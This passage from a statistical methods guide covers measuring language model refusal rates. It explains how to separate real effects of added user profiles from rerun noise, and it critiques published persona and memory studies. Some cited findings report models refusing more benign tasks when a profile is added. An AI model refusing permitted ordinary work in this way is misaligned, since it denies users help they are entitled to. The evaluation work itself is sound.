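Pooling is useful when there are few samples per prompt and the prompts are similar, but it can mislead when the prompts fall into distinct groups. Suppose the list also contains requests for copyrighted text, which the language model refuses only 40% of the time. If it refuses one of these requests twice in five samples, the same pooled model estimates p as 10/15, or 67%, although the refusal rate is 40% both for that prompt's samples and for similar prompts. The evaluator should fit such groups separately.

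A beta distribution can also give poor estimates when refusal probabilities are bunched at 0 and 1. In the example with probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, only a prompt with p = 0.5 can produce four refusals and one answer, but a beta distribution with the same mean and variance as that list puts such a prompt's refusal probability at 80%. The evaluator can detect the poor fit by comparing predicted and observed counts. With five samples per prompt, the beta distribution predicts that about 35 of 1,000 prompts will have exactly four refusals, while the actual list would produce about 16.

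A mixture of several beta distributions can fit such a list better. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted mixtures of one to four such distributions to results from maths and science tests. They used five trials per question to estimate two measures over 60 trials, including the chance that all 60 would succeed. The equivalent in a refusal test is the chance that the model refuses a prompt all 60 times. On one set of 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 points, against 13.7 when they treated each question's observed success rate as its true probability.

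The pooled model's advantage disappeared when there was enough data to calculate the measure directly. Tironi and colleagues recommend direct estimates once there are at least as many trials as attempts of interest. Their model assumes independent trials, and they did not test it on refusals. An evaluator who wants to know how a prompt behaves over five attempts should therefore take at least five samples, and use a pooled model mainly to estimate behavior over many more attempts.

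## Telling a real change in refusals from the variation between reruns

Suppose an evaluator sends a list of prompts once unchanged and once with a user profile added, then looks for refusal labels that changed. Some will change even if the profile has no effect. If a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.8 in both conditions, the two labels differ 32% of the time, the same rate as for two runs without the profile.

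The expected number of these flips across a whole list is the number of prompts times twice the average of p(1 − p). The mix of prompts in the previous section has an average p(1 − p) of 0.025, so a list of 1,000 would produce about 50 flips, roughly half from refusal to answer and half the other way. Someone who read all 50 could probably explain many of them as effects of the profile, even though they happened by chance.

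### Comparing each condition with itself

The remedy is to rerun each condition and count how often its labels change when the prompt stays the same. Let p be a prompt's refusal probability without the profile and q its refusal probability with it. One sample from each condition will disagree with probability

between = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two samples without the profile disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two with it disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these is

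within = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

between − within = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

This is the same calculation used to separate a grader's noise from differences between responses. If the profile lowers the refusal probability from 0.8 to 0.6, samples from different conditions disagree 44% of the time. Reruns disagree 32% of the time without the profile and 48% with it, an average of 40%. The difference between 44% and 40% is 0.04, the square of the 0.2 change in refusal probability.

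The calculation needs at least two samples per condition to measure how often reruns disagree. Even then, the estimate for one prompt is very rough. If each condition gives one refusal and one answer, half of the four pairs across conditions disagree, and the two samples within each condition also disagree, so the estimate is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The true squared difference can't be negative, but the evaluator should keep negative estimates when averaging over the list of prompts, because dropping them would make the average too high.

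Suppose that, of 1,000 prompts, 50 change label between reruns without the profile, 60 change between reruns with it, and an average of 80 change between a run without it and a run with it. The reruns average 55 changes, so the excess is 80 − 55 = 25, and (p − q)² averages 0.025 per prompt. The profile would give the same excess if it completely reversed the outcome for 25 prompts or if it moved the refusal probability of 100 prompts by 50 percentage points.

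It doesn't show the direction of the change either, because squaring removes the sign. The difference in refusal rates is still needed, and each measure can miss an effect that the other detects. The table shows three possible effects of a profile on 1,000 prompts.

| Effect of the profile | Change in refusal rate | Extra flips expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 100 prompts fall from 0.8 to 0.6 | −2 points | 4 |
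| 50 prompts fall from 0.9 to 0.1 and 50 rise from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 | 64 |

Four extra flips would not be noticeable among the 50 to 60 that occur anyway, but a two-point fall in the refusal rate would probably be detectable. In the last row, the refusal rate stays the same although the profile strongly affects 100 prompts.

### Testing for a change in the average

McNemar's test checks for a change in the average refusal rate by comparing the number of flips in each direction. If the profile doesn't change any prompt's refusal probability, each flip is equally likely to go either way. 50 flips would have to split at least 33 to 17 to be significant at the 5% level. The test therefore allows for rerun variation even with one response per condition. It cannot show whether flips that balance out are noise or real effects in opposite directions.

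Both conditions should use the same prompts, because differences between prompts then largely cancel. In the example with 1,000 prompts and one sample per condition, the standard error of the difference in refusal rates is about 0.7 points. It would be about 1.6 points with a separate random set of prompts for each condition.

Wang gives a similar example for HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. When accuracy is about 50%, two models tested on separate sets of problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either testing both models on the same problems or averaging repeated samples reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

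### How many samples a single prompt needs

Detecting a change in one particular prompt takes far more samples. For an 80% chance of a result that is significant at the 5% level, the number needed in each condition is approximately

k = 7.85 × [ p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ] / (p − q)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 the chance of detecting the change.

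| Refusal probabilities | Samples per condition |
|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | about 20 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | about 80 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | about 290 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | about 280 |

If the probability of refusal falls from 0.8 to 0.6, a comparison of one sample per condition shows no change 56% of the time and a change in the wrong direction, from answer to refusal, 12% of the time.

### Why flipped prompts exaggerate the effect

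Measuring the change in refusals only among the prompts that flipped overstates it. Suppose the profile lowers the refusal probability of 100 prompts from 0.8 to 0.6. On average, 32 prompts flip from refusal to answer and 12 flip the other way. Among these 44 prompts, the refusal rate falls from 73% to 27%, a drop of 45 points, although the true drop is 20.

This is regression to the mean. Some prompts enter the selected group because their first results were unusual, and new results tend to be closer to their true probabilities. It also happens if the evaluator tests the profile only on prompts that the model refused in an earlier run. With the example's mix, the model refuses about 850 of 1,000 prompts in the first run. If it gets the same 850 prompts again without the profile, it refuses about 825, so the refusal rate falls from 100% to 97%.

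The evaluator can avoid selection bias by using the first results only to choose prompts, then sampling both conditions again and reporting only the new results. When Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had flipped, only 22 flipped again. Selection may partly explain this, although the change of GPU probably contributed too.

### Running the two conditions fairly

The evaluator should interleave the conditions, sending the requests for each prompt in random order over the same period, so that both conditions run under the same model updates and server load. Suppose instead that all the requests without the profile run on Monday and all those with it run on Tuesday, after an unannounced model update that lowers a prompt's refusal probability from 0.8 to 0.6. The calculation gives an excess of 0.04 even if the profile has no effect. Comparing the reruns doesn't reveal the update, because each was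 compared with a run from the same day.

Using the same seed in both conditions does not reliably cancel the random variation. The profile changes the token probabilities, and once the two responses differ, the same random number can select unrelated words. Wang calls fixing the seed brittle because it works only for exactly the same model. A shared seed also can't be used to measure the rerun baseline, because it may reproduce the same response. The reruns would then seem never to disagree, and every flip would look like an effect of the profile.

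Temperature zero creates a similar problem, because greedy decoding turns most refusal probabilities into 0 or 1. It can hide one change in p and turn another into a complete reversal. Reruns almost never disagree, so nearly every flip does result from the added text. However, if refusal and compliance were nearly tied, an extra space or a different greeting might have flipped the same prompt. The evaluator therefore needs a baseline of harmless edits as well as reruns.

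A neutral profile, such as a few sentences about hobbies, is a useful control at any temperature. If refusals change as much with it as with a statement of the user's religion, the religion is probably not the cause.

### Studies of profiles, personas and memory

Several studies have compared refusals across user profiles, often with only one response per prompt in each condition. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia, using six versions of the request. Three versions stated that the user was Black, White or Singaporean, and three gave the instruction in African American English, Singlish or standard English. The total of 26,628 responses works out to one from each model for each version of each opening, so there are no reruns to use as a baseline.

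Qwen never refused. Gemma refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the profile described the user as Black instead of White, a difference of about 166 prompts. Rerun variation cannot plausibly explain this. Even if the prompts Gemma refused under one profile were all different from those it refused under the other, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 80 prompts.

The evidence about individual prompts is weaker. Haq and Saldías found 706 prompts that got a refusal in some versions but not in others, and concluded that the stated race triggered the refusals. But a prompt with a 10% chance of refusal in each of its six versions would give mixed results 47% of the time. Running one version of each prompt six times would show how many mixed results to expect by chance. Haq and Saldías also compare three replies about anarchism in Algeria and attribute the differences in content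 to the one word that changed in the profile, but ordinary sampling could produce similar differences.

This result also depends on the definition of refusal. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were explicit, such as "I cannot". The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. The profile may therefore have affected Gemma's handling of unfinished sentences more than its assessment of whether requests were safe.

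*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested eight models with access to tools on 176 harmful tasks and benign versions of them. Each request came with no profile, a short neutral profile about work and hobbies, or the same profile plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." DeepSeek 3.2 refused 47.7% of the harmful tasks without a profile, 56.8% with the neutral profile and 61.9% with the disclosure. Almost two-thirds of the increase appeared with the neutral profile, which did not mention health.

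Yildirim used McNemar's test and corrected for the number of models. On both the harmful and the benign tasks, adding the disclosure to the neutral profile did not significantly change the refusal rate of any model. Some of the changes from no profile to the full profile were significant, including a rise in Claude Opus 4.5's refusal rate on benign tasks from 27.8% to 46.0%.

The number of labels that changed can also be calculated from the published results. When the disclosure was added, GPT 5.2 refused 11 more harmful tasks (p = 0.161), which implies about 51 flips, 31 towards refusal and 20 away from it. DeepSeek 3.2 refused nine more (p = 0.064), which implies 19 flips, 14 towards refusal and 5 away from it.

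GPT 5.2's labels changed on 29% of the tasks after a single sentence was added. If they also change on 29% of tasks in a plain rerun, the sentence has little effect on individual tasks. If they change on only 10%, the remaining 19 points would indicate strong effects, many of them in opposite directions. The results fit either explanation because they include only one outcome per task in each condition.

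Guo, Guo and colleagues found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) that personal context made models less safe. They gave five models memories of a user's earlier, harmless conversations and then sent harmful requests. The share of harmful responses from GPT-4o rose from 14.5% without memory to between 24.5% and 29.3%, depending on the memory system. The results with memory are averages over ten user roles.

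The results without memory are probably less precise. They are whole percentages in all eight categories of harm, which would fit 100 requests per category with one response each. The standard error could then be as large as five percentage points for a single category and about 1.5 for a model's average. The smallest overall increase, from 23.1% to 26.8% for GPT-4o mini, would still be more than twice its standard error. But all five memory systems share the same baseline for each model, so an unusually low baseline would exaggerate all five increases.

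Studies of personas have used other baselines. *No for Some, Yes for Others* asked 16 models how a particular kind of person would label a text, using temperature zero and nine wordings of the question. On the offensiveness task, Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2% of requests that mentioned a persona and almost none of those that didn't. The nine wordings serve as a baseline of harmless edits, and they affected refusals less than the personas did. The choice of model and task had a larger effect than either, and the paper concludes that persona effects "have been overestimated".

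*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) compared how much refusal rates varied within each category of persona with how much they varied among control personas. This is a better test than comparing each persona with a single prompt without a persona, which would not show how much rates vary among controls. Personas with similar meanings also got different refusal rates, so some of the variation may come from the wording rather than the identity described.

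*Behavioral Coherence* (2025), one of two studies that repeated their runs, had Llama 3.1 8B answer a survey about abortion as each of 627 personas, using three seeds. The model refused 52, 64 and 55 times. Because two seeds differed by 12 refusals, or about two percentage points, a gap of that size between two sets of personas is weak evidence of a real difference. The totals do not show whether the model refused the same personas each time.

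*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) ran 50 mental health questions three times in each of three conditions: no stated identity, a straight identity and an LGBTQIA+ identity. It found that stating an identity did not lead the model to avoid the questions. If none of the 150 responses in a condition was avoidant, the average avoidance rate for those questions is probably below about 2%. The test could easily miss a smaller effect.

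### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the comparison and to judge whether the difference is larger than the rerun variation:

- The exact text of both conditions, including the system prompt and where the profile appears, and how the evaluator chose the prompts.
- The model version, temperature, top-p, top-k, maximum response length and reasoning mode, with the seeds if the evaluator set them.
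- The number of samples k per prompt in each condition, the dates, and the order of the requests.
- The serving stack, including the hardware, number format, software version and batch size. For a closed service, the provider and the name of the model version may be all that is available.
- The grader, its instructions and temperature, the treatment of partial answers and incoherent text, and the results of any human review.
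- The refusal rate in each condition and the difference between them, with a 95% confidence interval that takes account of the pairing.
- The rerun disagreement within each condition, next to the disagreement between conditions.
- Whether the results for any highlighted prompts come from fresh samples.

Larsen is a good example of how to report settings. One table lists the vLLM, PyTorch and CUDA versions, the GPU model, the batch size, and the sampling and grader settings. The paper also gives the grading prompt and explains how the software extracted a label from the grader's reply.

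For the profile in which the refusal probability of 100 of the 1,000 prompts falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the main result could be reported like this: "With two samples per prompt in each condition at temperature 1, the refusal rate on this list fell from 85.0% to 83.0%, a difference of −2.0 points (95% confidence interval −3.1 to −0.9). Two responses to the same prompt had different labels in 6.2% of pairs from different conditions and 5.8% of pairs from the same condition."
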